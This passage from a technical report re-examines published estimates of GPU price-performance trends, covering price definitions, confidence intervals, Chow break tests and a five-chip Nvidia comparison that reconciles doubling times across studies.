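Large buyers also pay to connect their servers to each other. Cottier and colleagues assumed that this network takes 19% of the total cost of a cluster, which multiplies the cost per GPU by 1.23 (1 / 0.81). An A100 bought for $15,000 in 2020 would cost about $31,000 with its share of the server and network:

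$15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 ≈ $31,000

Cottier and colleagues multiply the cost of every cluster by the same 1.23 to account for networking, so their method could not detect whether a change in the network's share of the cost altered the slope. An expert they consulted estimated that share at 10% to 20% of the total for clusters of A100s. If it had risen from 10% to 20% over six years, the total cost would have grown about 2% a year faster than the cost of the servers alone.

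Changing what the price covers partway through a series is more likely to distort the trend than adding the same costs throughout. Del Sozzo and colleagues list prices for single GPUs, but they had to estimate the price of the B300, the newest in their data, from a platform that joins several GPUs on one board. Some of the board's cost may be included in that estimate. If the estimate is 10% too high, it lowers the growth rate for their 18 yearly winners by only about 0.2 percentage points. Epoch AI's 2026 series also mixes kinds of price, since it uses procurement costs for Google's and Amazon's chips, but this has little effect on the slope.

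### Spreading the price over two years

Epoch AI's 2023 study followed Cotra's 2020 report in spreading each GPU's launch price over a two-year working life, which changes the level of the price-performance trend but not its doubling time.

The slope would change if newer chips stayed in use longer than older ones. If a chip's working life doubled from two years to four over a decade, total operations per dollar would gain one extra doubling, and Epoch AI's doubling time would drop from 2.1 years to about 1.7. That gain belongs in a forecast of how much computation a dollar will buy but not in a measure of hardware progress.

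### Turning rents into prices

For chips without a clear launch price, such as Google's TPUs, Epoch AI estimated a purchase price from the rent that Google Cloud charged on 3 July 2023. It assumed that 40% of the rent was profit and added up the rest over two years of continuous use. A chip rented at $2 an hour, for example, would be priced at about $21,000, which is $1.20 an hour for two years.

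Rent also covers the server, the network, electricity and the building. Launch prices for the other chips leave these costs out, so rented chips probably look like worse value than they would if Google sold them. The 40% is also a guess. When Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of training large AI models, cloud rents gave estimates about twice as high on average as the cost of owning the hardware and powering it. Training costs grew at similar rates by both methods, 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold a year. Using rents throughout instead of purchase prices therefore seems to affect the level much more than the trend.

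Using rents to price only some of the chips can change the slope of the trend line, as a change in the mix of chips does. Suppose chips priced from rents look 40% too expensive and make up a fifth of the list in the second half of the 2010–2023 period, but none of it in the first half. By the formula for a one-time jump, this would lengthen the doubling time only slightly, from 2.1 years to about 2.15.

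The date of the rents could matter too, because a 2017 TPU is priced at its 2023 rent and a 2017 GPU at its 2017 launch price. If Google had cut the rent by 30% in the meantime, the TPU would appear to offer 43% more computation per dollar than it did when new. That would slow the measured growth, as discounts on old cards do in series of market prices.

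## Confidence intervals and breaks in the trend

Chips on sale at the same time can differ 30-fold in price-performance, so a fitted line is uncertain even when researchers agree on the prices and the number format. Most studies express this uncertainty as a confidence interval. If researchers drew many new sets of chips from the same underlying trend and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true growth rate.

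### The standard error of a slope

The width of the interval depends on the standard error of the growth rate β:

SE(β) = s / (SD(t) × √n)

Here s is the typical distance of a chip from the line, measured in logarithms, SD(t) is the standard deviation of the release dates, and n is the number of chips. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of β, and a 90% interval about 1.645.

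If release dates are spread evenly over T years, their standard deviation, SD(t), is T/√12, or about 0.29T. Halving the period therefore doubles the standard error if the number of chips stays the same. In practice, a period half as long also contains about half as many chips, so the standard error grows about 2.8-fold.

The four FP32 and FP16 trends in Epoch AI's 2022 study show both effects. The table converts its 95% intervals from doubling times to log growth rates:

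| Chips in the fit | Number | β per year | Half-width of interval | Width relative to all 470 | Width expected from the number of chips alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs, FP32 | 470 | 0.282 | 0.027 | 1 | 1 |
| GPUs with an FP16 speed | 91 | 0.301 | 0.109 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Best GPU of each month, FP32 | 57 | 0.235 | 0.038 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| GPUs used in machine learning, FP32 | 26 | 0.336 | 0.114 | 4.2 | 4.3 |

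The small number of chips explains the whole width of the machine-learning interval. The FP16 interval is wider than its number of chips would suggest because the FP16 data cover only about half as many years. That should double the predicted width to about 4.5 times that of the full list, close to the actual 4.0.

The monthly winners have a narrow interval for a different reason. Picking winners removes most of the scatter between GPUs of good and poor value. Assuming release dates were evenly spread, the typical GPU on the full list was a factor of 3.7 above or below the line, while the typical winner was within a factor of 1.9 of its own line.

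### Why the intervals look lopsided

Epoch AI estimates a doubling time of 2.07 years for machine-learning GPUs, with an interval of 1.54 to 3.13. The interval extends 1.06 years above the estimate but only 0.53 below it. In orders of magnitude per year, the estimate is 0.146 and the interval is 0.096 to 0.195, which is symmetric to within rounding.

The doubling time is ln 2 divided by β, so equal steps in growth rate become unequal steps in years. If the half-width of the interval is a fraction r of the growth rate, and T is the estimated doubling time, the interval runs from T/(1 + r) to T/(1 − r). For an estimate of 2.5 years:

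| Half-width as a share of the growth rate | Interval for the doubling time (years) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 to 2.8 |
| 25% | 2.0 to 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.7 to 5.0 |
| 90% | 1.3 to 25 |
| 100% or more | No upper limit |

If the half-width of a confidence interval is 100% or more of the estimated growth rate, the data are compatible with no growth. Epoch AI's FP16 trend in raw speed has a half-width of 50%, so its estimated doubling time of 2.91 years has an interval from 1.94 to 5.83 years.

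A reader who takes the midpoint of a published confidence interval as the estimate will get too long a doubling time. The midpoint of 1.54 and 3.13 years is 2.34 years, but the actual estimate is 2.07 years.

### Three ways to calculate an interval

Epoch AI's 2022 and 2023 estimates are almost equally uncertain. The 2022 study gives a 95% interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years. The 2023 study gives a 90% bootstrap interval of 1.6 to 2.91 years, which would widen to about 1.5 to 3.2 years at 95%. The symmetry of the 2022 intervals suggests that they come from the standard regression formula.

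Del Sozzo and colleagues use the delta method, which replaces the curve relating growth rate to doubling time with a straight line that touches it at the estimate. The standard error of the doubling time is then

SE(T) = (ln 2 / β²) × SE(β)

and the interval runs from T(1 − r) to T(1 + r), which is symmetric in years. For the 26 machine-learning GPUs, it would give 1.4 to 2.8 years instead of 1.5 to 3.1, so it is too low at both ends.

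The approximation has little effect on Del Sozzo and colleagues' main results, because their intervals are narrow. For FP16 price-performance, the number of chips (68) and the fit's R² (0.90) imply a 90% interval of about 1.9 to 2.2 years by either method. The published intervals may differ slightly because they use robust standard errors, which allow some chips to scatter more than others.

### Counting the same chip many times

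AI Impacts' bootstrap interval for FP32 at market prices is 16.3 to 18.1 years per tenfold gain. The interval extends about 5% either side of the estimated growth rate, half the relative uncertainty of Epoch AI's fit to 470 GPUs. Yet AI Impacts fits its line only to the cheapest offer in each ten-day window, and the same few cards can be the cheapest for months.

The formula for the standard error treats each of the about 320 ten-day windows between March 2011 and January 2020 as an independent observation. But a card that is the best offer in 20 successive windows provides little more information than it would in one, apart from small movements in its price.

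Duplicate entries can make a confidence interval much too narrow. Suppose a list has nine chips and an analyst enters each of them seven times. The fitted slope doesn't change, but its calculated standard error drops to about a third of the correct value. A bootstrap that resamples the 63 entries also understates the standard error.

Epoch AI counted nine data points behind AI Impacts' FP16 trend with tensor cores. The market-price version of that trend uses monthly minimums over five years, or about 60 points. If those also come from about nine chips, the interval for the doubling time should be roughly 1.0 to 2.2 years, not 1.2 to 1.6. AI Impacts doesn't explain what its bootstrap resampled, but resampling whole chips, with all their prices, would have kept repeated prices for the same chip from making the interval too narrow.

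Del Sozzo and colleagues' 68 GPUs with prices belong to 12 generations, and chips of one generation share much of their design, so they aren't fully independent observations. In the worst case, where each generation counts as a single observation, the 90% confidence interval for the FP16 doubling time would widen to about 1.7 to 2.4 years.

### Errors that build up

Epoch AI's spending-weighted average for 2023 to 2025 has a 90% bootstrap interval of 36% to 66% growth a year. The ordinary regression formula gives a similar interval, about 36% to 63%. Both methods assume that each quarter's distance from the trend line is independent of the previous quarter's. But the average is above the line for two quarters, below it for the next six and above it for the last four.

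Farmer and Lafond set out two models of such data in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). The first is the usual trend line, on which a good year leaves no trace in the next:

yₜ = y₀ + μt + nₜ

The second is a random walk with drift, which starts each period from wherever the last one ended:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

A random walk with drift treats each change in the logarithm of price-performance as a constant growth rate plus random noise. Shocks accumulate, so forecasts become less certain the further ahead they reach, even if the growth rate is known exactly. Farmer and Lafond, who track cost rather than price-performance, preferred this model for records of technological progress.

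Under a random walk, the best estimate of the growth rate is the average change from one quarter to the next. For Epoch AI's twelve quarters, this average is about 40% a year, with a 90% interval of 13% to 73%, or doubling times of 5.5 to 1.3 years. The published interval for the doubling time is 2.3 to 1.4 years.

The random walk suits a quarterly average better than a list of chips. Buyers keep the gains from one generation when they move to the next, so a jump in the average persists. A gaming card's advantage over a data-centre chip released the same month does not carry over to later chips, so the trend line is a reasonable model for that difference.

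### What no interval includes

A confidence interval describes how much the slope would vary if the same researcher collected similar chips and treated them in the same way. It doesn't account for the researcher's choices, such as which price data to use. AI Impacts found a tenfold gain every 12 years using the Kaggle prices and every 16 years using the Kaggle and Passmark prices combined, and both results lie outside its interval for the Passmark prices alone.

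The choice of number format can matter more than the uncertainty a confidence interval measures. Epoch AI's 95% interval for the doubling time of FP32 price-performance, 2.24 to 2.72 years, excludes the two-year doubling time of Moore's law. One of the study's researchers later reviewed it and judged it accurate in a narrow technical sense but possibly misleading, because FP32 speed ignores tensor cores and shorter formats. By then, the researcher thought effective computing power was probably growing faster than Moore's law. A larger sample of FP32 speeds would have narrowed the interval without moving it towards that conclusion.

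### Which published figures differ by more than chance

Two intervals that don't overlap are sufficient evidence of a difference, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, but overlapping intervals don't rule one out. A better test divides the gap between two growth rates by the standard error of the gap:

z = (β₁ − β₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

A z above 1.96 means that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. The next table applies the test to published intervals, treating the estimates as independent. The standard error for Del Sozzo and colleagues comes from their R².

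| First estimate | Second estimate | Doubling times (years) | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI 2022, all GPUs | Same study, machine-learning GPUs | 2.5 and 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP16 | Epoch AI 2026, spending-weighted | 2.0 and 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Epoch AI 2022, FP16 | AI Impacts, FP16 at market prices | 2.3 and 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Epoch AI 2022, all GPUs | Epoch AI 2026, spending-weighted | 2.5 and 1.7 | 1.9 |
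| Epoch AI 2022, all GPUs | Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP16 | 2.5 and 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Epoch AI 2022, FP16 | AI Impacts, FP16 with tensor cores | 2.3 and 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Epoch AI 2022, all GPUs | AI Impacts, FP32 at market prices | 2.5 and 5.1 | 10 |

Only the last difference, between doubling times of 2.5 and 5.1 years, is secure. Counting generations instead of chips in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data reduces a gap of 3.1 standard errors to about 1.7. Tripling the standard error of AI Impacts' tensor-core trend, to allow for repeated chips, reduces a gap of 3.2 standard errors to about 1.8. Tripling the standard error of AI Impacts' FP32 trend still leaves a gap of more than eight standard errors, so the disagreement between 2.5 and 5.1 years must come from differences in method.

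### Testing for a change of slope

All these intervals assume one growth rate for the whole period. A structural break is a date at which the trend itself changes. The standard test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, applies when the researcher can name the date in advance. It compares one line through all the data with two separate lines, one before the date and one after:

F = [(S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [S₂ / (n − 4)]

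S₁ is the sum of the squared distances from the single line, and S₂ is the same sum for the two lines. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test is whether the improvement is larger than two extra parameters would produce by chance.

No published study seems to have run such a test on GPU price-performance. Epoch AI's spending-weighted series is a natural candidate because it grew slowly until mid-2024. For a break after the second quarter of 2024, S₁ is 0.238 and S₂ is 0.029, which gives an F of about 29. This is above the 5% threshold of about 4.5 for 12 observations.

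The result overstates the evidence, partly because the break date was chosen after seeing the data. When the date is unknown, researchers calculate the F statistic at every possible date and take the largest. This search needs a higher threshold, because testing many dates makes a large F more likely to occur by chance. In Epoch AI's series, the largest F is about 35 and puts the start of the new trend in the last quarter of 2024, when Blackwell chips first appear in the sales figures.

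*TasteVal* (2026), a study of how well AI systems choose research experiments, tested for a break in the trend at each model's release date by fitting separate lines before and after it, with at least three models on each side. For one of its two measures, the largest F statistic was 7.2. That would be significant in an ordinary F table for any list of eight or more points, but a bootstrap of the whole search gave a p-value of 0.12, so the study kept a single line. For the other measure, how efficiently the systems used computing power for experiments, it found a clear break in December 2025. Treating that date as known narrowed the confidence interval for the later doubling time, because the interval no longer included uncertainty about the date.

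Other methods allow several breaks. Bai's 1997 procedure finds them one at a time, while Bai and Perron's 1998 procedure finds them all at once (*Break-Point Date Estimation for Nonstationary Autoregressive and Predictive Regression Models*, 2023). Nordhaus instead fixed the bends in his long series at ten-year intervals.

The Chow test is also limited by its assumption of normal linear regression, as *Detecting Structural breakpoints in natural gas and electricity wholesale prices* (2024) notes. Epoch AI's quarterly errors are not independent, which makes the F statistic too large. A random walk can look like a trend with a break. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts tests that distinguish the two among the major advances in the field, but twelve quarters are too few for such a test to be conclusive. One software implementation, described in *LLM-Augmented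 Changepoint Detection* (2026), requires at least 20 observations for a Chow test.

Lists of chips have more observations but also more scatter. If the trend breaks at the midpoint of an evenly spread list, each half has half the chips and half the years, so the standard error of the difference between the two slopes is four times that of a single slope fitted to the whole list. For a change to be statistically significant, the doubling time would have to rise from about 2.1 to 3.1 years in Epoch AI's list of 470 GPUs, and from about 1.2 to 6.5 years in the list of 26 machine-learning GPUs.

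### The 2006 cut-off

Epoch AI started its analysis in 2006, treating that year as a break in the trend without testing it. The year is not an exact dividing line, because the GeForce 8800 GTX has a published FLOP/s figure but the GeForce 7900 GX2, also from 2006, does not.

A test for a break would have been little help, since nobody could verify the speeds before it. But including the 15 dropped entries could easily have moved the estimate outside its confidence interval. They date from about 2003 on average. If they lay a factor of ten below the fitted line, extended backwards, adding them to the 470 GPUs would have shortened the doubling time from 2.46 to about 2.2 years, just below the interval's lower end of 2.24, although they would make up only 3% of the list.

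### Plateaus

A series of record prices is flat between records, so a plateau suggests a slowdown only if it is unusually long. AI Impacts' launch prices have two plateaus, one from early 2009 to 2011 and one from 2017 to the end of the data in January 2020.

AI Impacts' trend corresponds to a log growth rate of about 0.18 a year. At that rate, if each new record had been about 30% better than the last, records would have arrived every 1.4 years on average. If they had arrived at random, about one gap in six would have lasted 2.5 years or more. Two plateaus of two to three years in 12 years are therefore weak evidence that growth had slowed.

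The second plateau is especially hard to test because it had not ended by the end of the data. A break test needs points on both sides of the possible break, and every ten-day minimum from 2017 to 2020 repeats the same record. The flat stretch adds 70 or more points to the fit but almost no information about the next record.

AI Impacts' 2017 study found no particular sign of slowing between 2011 and 2017. It did conclude that progress had been about three times as fast over the previous quarter-century, with a tenfold gain every four years. That would be a much larger break in the trend than either plateau, but the earlier rate comes from other kinds of computer.

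### Tensor cores

The arrival of tensor cores is a better candidate for a Chow test because the hardware release dates, 2017 for FP16 and 2020 for FP32, can serve as the break dates.

A significant result would still be ambiguous. The test responds to a change in the level of the line as well as to a change in its slope, so a one-time jump would produce a large F even if the growth rate never changed. A single equation separates the two:

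ln P = a + βt + δD + γD(t − t₀)

D is 0 before the break date t₀ and 1 afterwards. δ is the size of the jump, and γ is the change in the growth rate. A forecast for the next decade should use β + γ, the growth rate since the break, and leave out δ.

In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data on 68 GPUs with prices, the jump would be far easier to detect than a change in growth rate. An eightfold gain in 2017 would be about seven standard errors in size. A change in growth rate would be significant only if it were large, for example if the doubling time fell from 2.4 years to 1.7, and it would have to be even larger after allowing for GPUs that share a design.

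### Moving the window

Starting AI Impacts' launch-price fit in 2011 instead of 2007 lengthened the estimated time for a tenfold gain from 12.5 to 13.5 years. Ending its market-price series before the 2017 mining boom shortened the market-price estimate from 17 years to 16. Each change is about as large as the margin of ±0.9 years on the market-price estimate.

Short series are much more sensitive to the choice of period. A log-linear fit to Epoch AI's spending-weighted average gives a doubling time of 1.7 years for all twelve quarters from 2023 to 2025, 4.0 years for 2023 and 2024, and 1.1 years for 2024 and 2025.

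## The same chips measured under each choice

Published estimates usually differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much each choice matters. We can measure the effect of each choice by applying them all to the same few chips. Changing one choice at a time then helps connect the published figures.

### Five Nvidia chips

The table lists Nvidia's main data-centre chips since 2016. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second.

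| Chip | Launch | Price | FP32, general-purpose units | FP32, tensor cores | FP16, fastest units | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | June 2016 | $5,699 | 9.3 | None | 18.7 | 299 |
| V100 | June 2017 | $10,664 | 16 | None | 125 | 2,000 |
| A100 | May 2020 | $15,000 | 19 | 160 | 312 | 4,992 |
| H100 | September 2022 | $30,000 | 67 | 495 | 990 | 15,840 |
| GB300 | August 2025 | $42,000 | 80 | 1,200 | 2,500 | 60,000 |

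The P100's speeds come from Nvidia's datasheet for the PCIe card, the version that plugs into a standard expansion slot. Most of the other speeds come from Epoch AI's hardware data. The tensor-core FP32 column uses Nvidia's 19-bit TF32 format, and the GB300's TPP is calculated from its FP4 speed.

The prices are less certain than the speeds. The V100 figure is a list price from *NVIDIA Tesla V100 Price Analysis*, published by Microway, a company that builds GPU servers. The A100 figure is the 2020 price that Cottier and colleagues collected, and the H100 figure is Epoch AI's estimate for 2023.

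In Epoch AI's 2026 data, the GB300 has a TPP of 60,000 and 2.33 times the price-performance of a $26,000 H100, so it must cost about $42,000. Epoch AI also says that this is about 5.5 times the P100's launch price, so the P100 must have cost about $7,700 in 2025 dollars, or $5,700 in 2016 dollars. That matches TechPowerUp's $5,699 launch price for the 16 GB PCIe card, so Epoch AI probably started from that card.

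### From 14 years to 1.8

The P100 and GB300 came out 9.17 years apart, and consumer prices rose by a factor of 1.345 in between. For general-purpose FP32, the arithmetic is:

- speed: 80 / 9.3 = 8.60 times as fast
- nominal price: 42,000 / 5,699 = 7.37 times as high
- real price: 42,000 / (5,699 × 1.345) = 5.48 times as high
- nominal gain in speed per dollar: 8.60 / 7.37 = 1.167
- real gain in speed per dollar: 8.60 / 5.48 = 1.57
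- nominal doubling time: 9.17 × ln 2 / ln 1.167 = 41 years
- real doubling time: 9.17 × ln 2 / ln 1.57 = 14 years

The same calculation with the other measures of speed gives much shorter doubling times. The last column uses a line fitted through all five chips instead of only the first and last.

| Arithmetic counted | Gain in speed | Real gain per dollar | Doubling time, nominal (years) | Doubling time, real (years) | Five-chip fit, real (years) |
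|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, general-purpose units | 8.6 | 1.6 | 41 | 14 | 11 |
| FP32, tensor cores once available | 129 | 24 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| FP16, tensor cores once available | 134 | 24 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| TPP | 201 | 37 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The last row reproduces Epoch AI's 37-fold gain. That gain gives a doubling time of 1.8 years, or 1.7 if the period is rounded to nine years.

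General-purpose FP32 speed per dollar has barely improved. In constant dollars, it fell from the P100 to the V100 and again to the A100, roughly doubled with the H100, and then fell slightly with the GB300. Measured in logarithms, the inflation adjustment accounts for two-thirds of the total real gain.

When the total gain is this small, the doubling time also depends heavily on which performance figure is used. Epoch AI's hardware data list three closely related Blackwell chips at 62, 80 and 90 trillion general-purpose FP32 operations per second. Using the lowest figure for the GB300 would give a real doubling time of 32 years, and using the highest would give 11 years.

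The 14-year figure is consistent with the 2.5-year doubling time that Epoch AI found for FP32 in 2022. Epoch's trend starts in 2006 and includes gaming cards, whose prices rose far more slowly. The five chips here start in 2016, just before Nvidia began to devote much of each data-centre chip to tensor cores.

Counting tensor cores as FP32 hardware shortens the FP32 doubling time from 14 years to 2.0 years. An FP32 doubling time is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also states which units did the arithmetic.

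### Most of the FP16 surprise came in one year

The FP16 doubling time of 2.0 years also depends on starting with the P100, which had no tensor cores. Real FP16 speed per dollar rose 3.6-fold in the year between the P100 and the V100. It then doubled every 3.0 years, both from the V100 to the H100 and from the H100 to the GB300.

A buyer who could use FP4 would see a different recent trend. On the TPP scale, the step from the H100 to the GB300 works out to a doubling every 1.9 years, because the GB300 runs FP4 three times as fast as FP8.

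### Uncertain prices at each end

Nvidia sold several versions of the P100. Microway's *NVIDIA Tesla P100 Price Analysis* listed the 16-gigabyte PCIe card at $7,374, well above TechPowerUp's figure for the same card. It listed the SXM2 version, a module with faster links to other GPUs, at $9,428. Nvidia's datasheet lists the module's speed as 10.6 trillion FP32 or 21.2 trillion FP16 operations per second.

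| Starting point | Price | Real doubling time, general-purpose FP32 (years) | FP16 (years) | TPP (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe card, TechPowerUp price | $5,699 | 14 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| PCIe card, Microway price | $7,374 | 9.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| SXM2 module, Microway price | $9,428 | 7.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The SXM2 module is the closest counterpart to the GB300, which is also a module with fast links. But Microway's figures are list prices for single units, while the GB300's price is an estimate of what large buyers paid. If large buyers in 2016 got a discount, the last two rows overstate progress.

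Mixing versions can also distort comparisons between one chip and the next. Microway charged 28% more for the P100 module than for the P100 card, but the same price for the V100 module and card. The price therefore rose 45% from the P100 to the V100 for cards, but only 13% for modules.

Epoch AI gives a price range of $38,000 to $49,000 for the GB300. Starting from the $5,699 card, the TPP doubling time varies only from 1.7 to 1.8 years across that range, but the general-purpose FP32 doubling time varies from 11 to 21 years. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* rates the standalone B300 at 13,500 trillion FP4 operations per second, 10% below the GB300. Using the B300 instead lengthens the TPP doubling time by only about 0.05 years if the price is the same.

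The A100 has the widest range of reported prices. Epoch AI cites about $10,000 for a standalone chip in 2023 and $25,000 per GPU in Nvidia's own server in 2020. Raising its price from $15,000 to $25,000 changes the five-chip FP16 doubling time by only about 0.01 years, because the A100 falls near the middle of the period.

Including the rest of the server in the price also has little effect on the doubling time. Cottier and colleagues found that a P100 server cost 1.54 times as much per GPU as the GPU alone. For the GB300, Epoch AI cites a report that Apple paid $3.7 million to $4 million for a rack of 72, or about $53,000 per chip. The P100 server price and the GB300 rack price give a TPP doubling time of 1.7 years. The comparison is rough, partly because the rack price includes networking. HSBC's lower estimate of $3 million a rack works out to $42,000 per chip, which would leave nothing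 for the rest of the rack after paying for the chips.

### From AI Impacts to Epoch AI's 2022 study

The five chips come from the same maker and the same list, so it is possible to change one choice at a time. Published studies rarely allow this, but the FP32 estimates from AI Impacts in 2020 and Epoch AI in 2022 come closest, because both organizations published intermediate results.

The steps are easier to compare as growth rates, in factors of ten per year, because these add up exactly. Years per tenfold gain exaggerate differences between slow trends.

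| Estimate | Years per tenfold gain | Doubling time (years) | Factors of ten per year | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, market prices, 2011–2020 | 17 | 5.1 | 0.059 | |
| AI Impacts, launch prices, 2011–2019 | 13.5 | 4.1 | 0.074 | 0.015 |
| AI Impacts, launch prices, from 2007 | 12.5 | 3.8 | 0.080 | 0.006 |
| Epoch AI, best GPU of each month | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.102 | 0.022 |
| Epoch AI, all 470 GPUs | 8.2 | 2.5 | 0.122 | 0.020 |

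The step from market prices to launch prices accounts for about a quarter of the total difference in growth rates, although it changes the doubling time by more years than any other step. The main change is the kind of price, but AI Impacts also compiled its launch-price list separately, from Wikipedia's lists and searches for popular GPUs, and tracked record lows instead of current offers.

Starting in 2007 instead of 2011 adds less than a tenth of the total. This is close to a clean test, since the list, the price definition and the selection rule stay the same. AI Impacts had no market prices from before 2011, so nobody can tell whether an earlier start would have had the same effect on that series.

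AI Impacts' series of record lows and Epoch AI's series of each month's best GPU use the same number format but differ in almost everything else, including the list of GPUs, the dates and the selection rule. Epoch AI also counted each selected GPU once, whereas AI Impacts counted a record again every ten days until a better chip replaced it.

The later end date probably explains about a third of this step. AI Impacts' data stopped in January 2020, during a plateau at $0.03 per billion FLOP/s. In September 2020 Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3080 at $699, or about $0.023 per billion FLOP/s at its peak of about 30 trillion FLOP/s. Measured from AI Impacts' lowest launch price at the start of 2011, the doubling time is about 4.1 years if the series ends in January 2020 and 3.8 years if it ends with the RTX 3080. Each doubling time uses only two points, so the comparison gives only the rough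 size of the effect.

Inflation can't explain the remaining two-thirds of the gap. AI Impacts used constant dollars, and if Epoch AI used nominal ones, converting them would make its trend faster and widen the gap. The rest must come from the lists and the selection rules, and the published results don't separate their effects.

**Moving from the best GPU of each month to all GPUs** adds about a third of the total difference, nearly as much as the previous step, in which most things changed. Epoch AI fitted both trends to the same data for the same years, so this step isolates the effect of which chips are counted.

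The size of each step would probably change if the steps came in a different order. For example, moving from the best GPUs to all GPUs might have had a different effect on AI Impacts' list, but no fit to all GPUs exists for that list.

### Where the figure of 14.7 years came from

Epoch AI's 2022 review gives a doubling time of 4.4 years for AI Impacts' FP32 trend, which corresponds to a tenfold gain every 14.7 years. AI Impacts never published that number, but it is close to 14.75, the midpoint between the 12.5 years for launch prices and the 17 years for market prices, so Epoch AI might have averaged the two.

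The review's other figures don't fit that explanation. It lists doubling times of 10.0 years for FP16 and 6.1 years for FP16 with tensor cores, but the midpoints of AI Impacts' launch and market results are 9 and 4.25 years.

A different error reproduces all three figures. AI Impacts reported that launch prices per FLOP/s *fell* by 17%, 26% and 46% a year. If someone mistakes those falls for *rises* in speed per dollar, the time for a tenfold gain is ln 10 / ln(1 + d) instead of ln 10 / −ln(1 − d), where d is the yearly percentage as a fraction:

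| Number format | Yearly fall in price | Correct years per tenfold gain | Years if the fall is read as a rise | Years listed in the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 17% | 12.4 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| FP16 | 26% | 7.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| FP16 with tensor cores | 46% | 3.7 | 6.1 | 6.1 |

Epoch AI doesn't explain how it converted the figures, so this is an inference, but three exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. The error made AI Impacts' trends look slower than they were. Correcting it shortens the FP32 doubling time at launch prices from 4.4 years to 3.7, closer to Epoch AI's 2.95 years for the best GPU of each month. It also shortens the doubling time for FP16 with tensor cores from 1.8 years to 1.1, further from Epoch AI's FP16 result of 2.3 years.

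### From 30% to 31% and 41%

Del Sozzo and colleagues compare their estimates of yearly growth in speed per dollar with Epoch AI's. They estimate 31% for FP32 and 41% for FP16, while Epoch AI estimates 30% for both. Neither comparison is like for like, so the similar FP32 figures don't necessarily confirm each other, and the FP16 gap isn't necessarily a disagreement.

Epoch AI's 30% is Rahman's figure, which includes a share of the server, while Del Sozzo and colleagues priced GPUs alone. Converting both to the same kind of dollars gives:

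| Dollars | Rahman | Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP32 | Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 30% | 31% | 41% |
| Nominal | 28% | 31% | 41% |
| Adjusted for consumer prices | 33% | 35% | 44% |

The FP32 figures are within about three percentage points of each other. Removing the server from Rahman's prices could move his figure by about two points in either direction, so price definitions could account for most of that gap. The chips, the dates and the measure of speed also differ, but their effects may cancel out.

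The biggest puzzle is which measure of speed is behind the 30% annual growth in price-performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare that figure with Epoch AI's finding that FP32 speed grew 28% a year. If both figures covered the same chips and number format, prices would have fallen about 1.5% a year. But the price of Nvidia's leading data-centre chip rose about fivefold between the P100 and the H100, so the 30% is almost certainly not based on general-purpose FP32 speed.

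In real dollars, general-purpose FP32 speed per dollar rose only 9% a year from the P100 to the H100, while FP16 speed per dollar rose 50% a year. From the V100 to the H100, FP16 speed per dollar rose 26% a year. Rahman's figure is closest to that 26%, so it may mostly measure FP16 gains among chips with tensor cores. This is only a guess, since his chips and prices differ from the ones here.

The FP16 gap is easier to explain because most of it comes from the arithmetic precision counted, not from the choice of chips or prices. On a log scale, growth rates of 30% and 40.8% a year differ by 0.080, and Del Sozzo and colleagues' own FP16 and FP32 trends differ by 0.070.

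### From 2.6 years to 1.7

In 2026, Epoch AI's headline doubling time fell from Rahman's estimate of 2.6 years to 1.7 years. No published result isolates the effect of each method change behind this drop, but two choices in the newer estimate can be reversed one at a time.

The first is the use of the GB300's FP4 speed, without which the fitted growth rate is 40% a year. The second is the fitted line. On the FP8 basis, the average price-performance rises from 0.92 in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.91 in the last quarter of 2025, relative to an H100 at its 2025 price. Comparing only those two quarters gives

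(1.91 / 0.92)^(1/2.75) − 1 ≈ 30% a year

which is the older growth rate. The fitted line is steeper because most of the gains came late in the period.

| Estimate | Yearly growth | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman, as published | 30% | 2.6 |
| Rahman, adjusted for consumer prices | 33% | 2.4 |
| Spending-weighted, first and last quarters, GB300 in FP8 | 30% | 2.6 |
| Spending-weighted, fitted line, GB300 in FP8 | 40% | 2.1 |
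| Spending-weighted, fitted line, GB300 in FP4 (as published) | 49% | 1.7 |

The chips, dates, prices, weights and measure of speed all differ between the second and third rows, but the growth rate differs by only about three points. Some of those changes probably offset each other.

The third row makes the drop from 2.6 years to 1.7 weak evidence that hardware began to improve faster, because FP4 and the uneven switch to Blackwell chips are enough to produce a drop of that size. It isn't a better estimate than the fifth row, though, because it uses only two of the twelve quarters and leaves out FP4, which some buyers can use.
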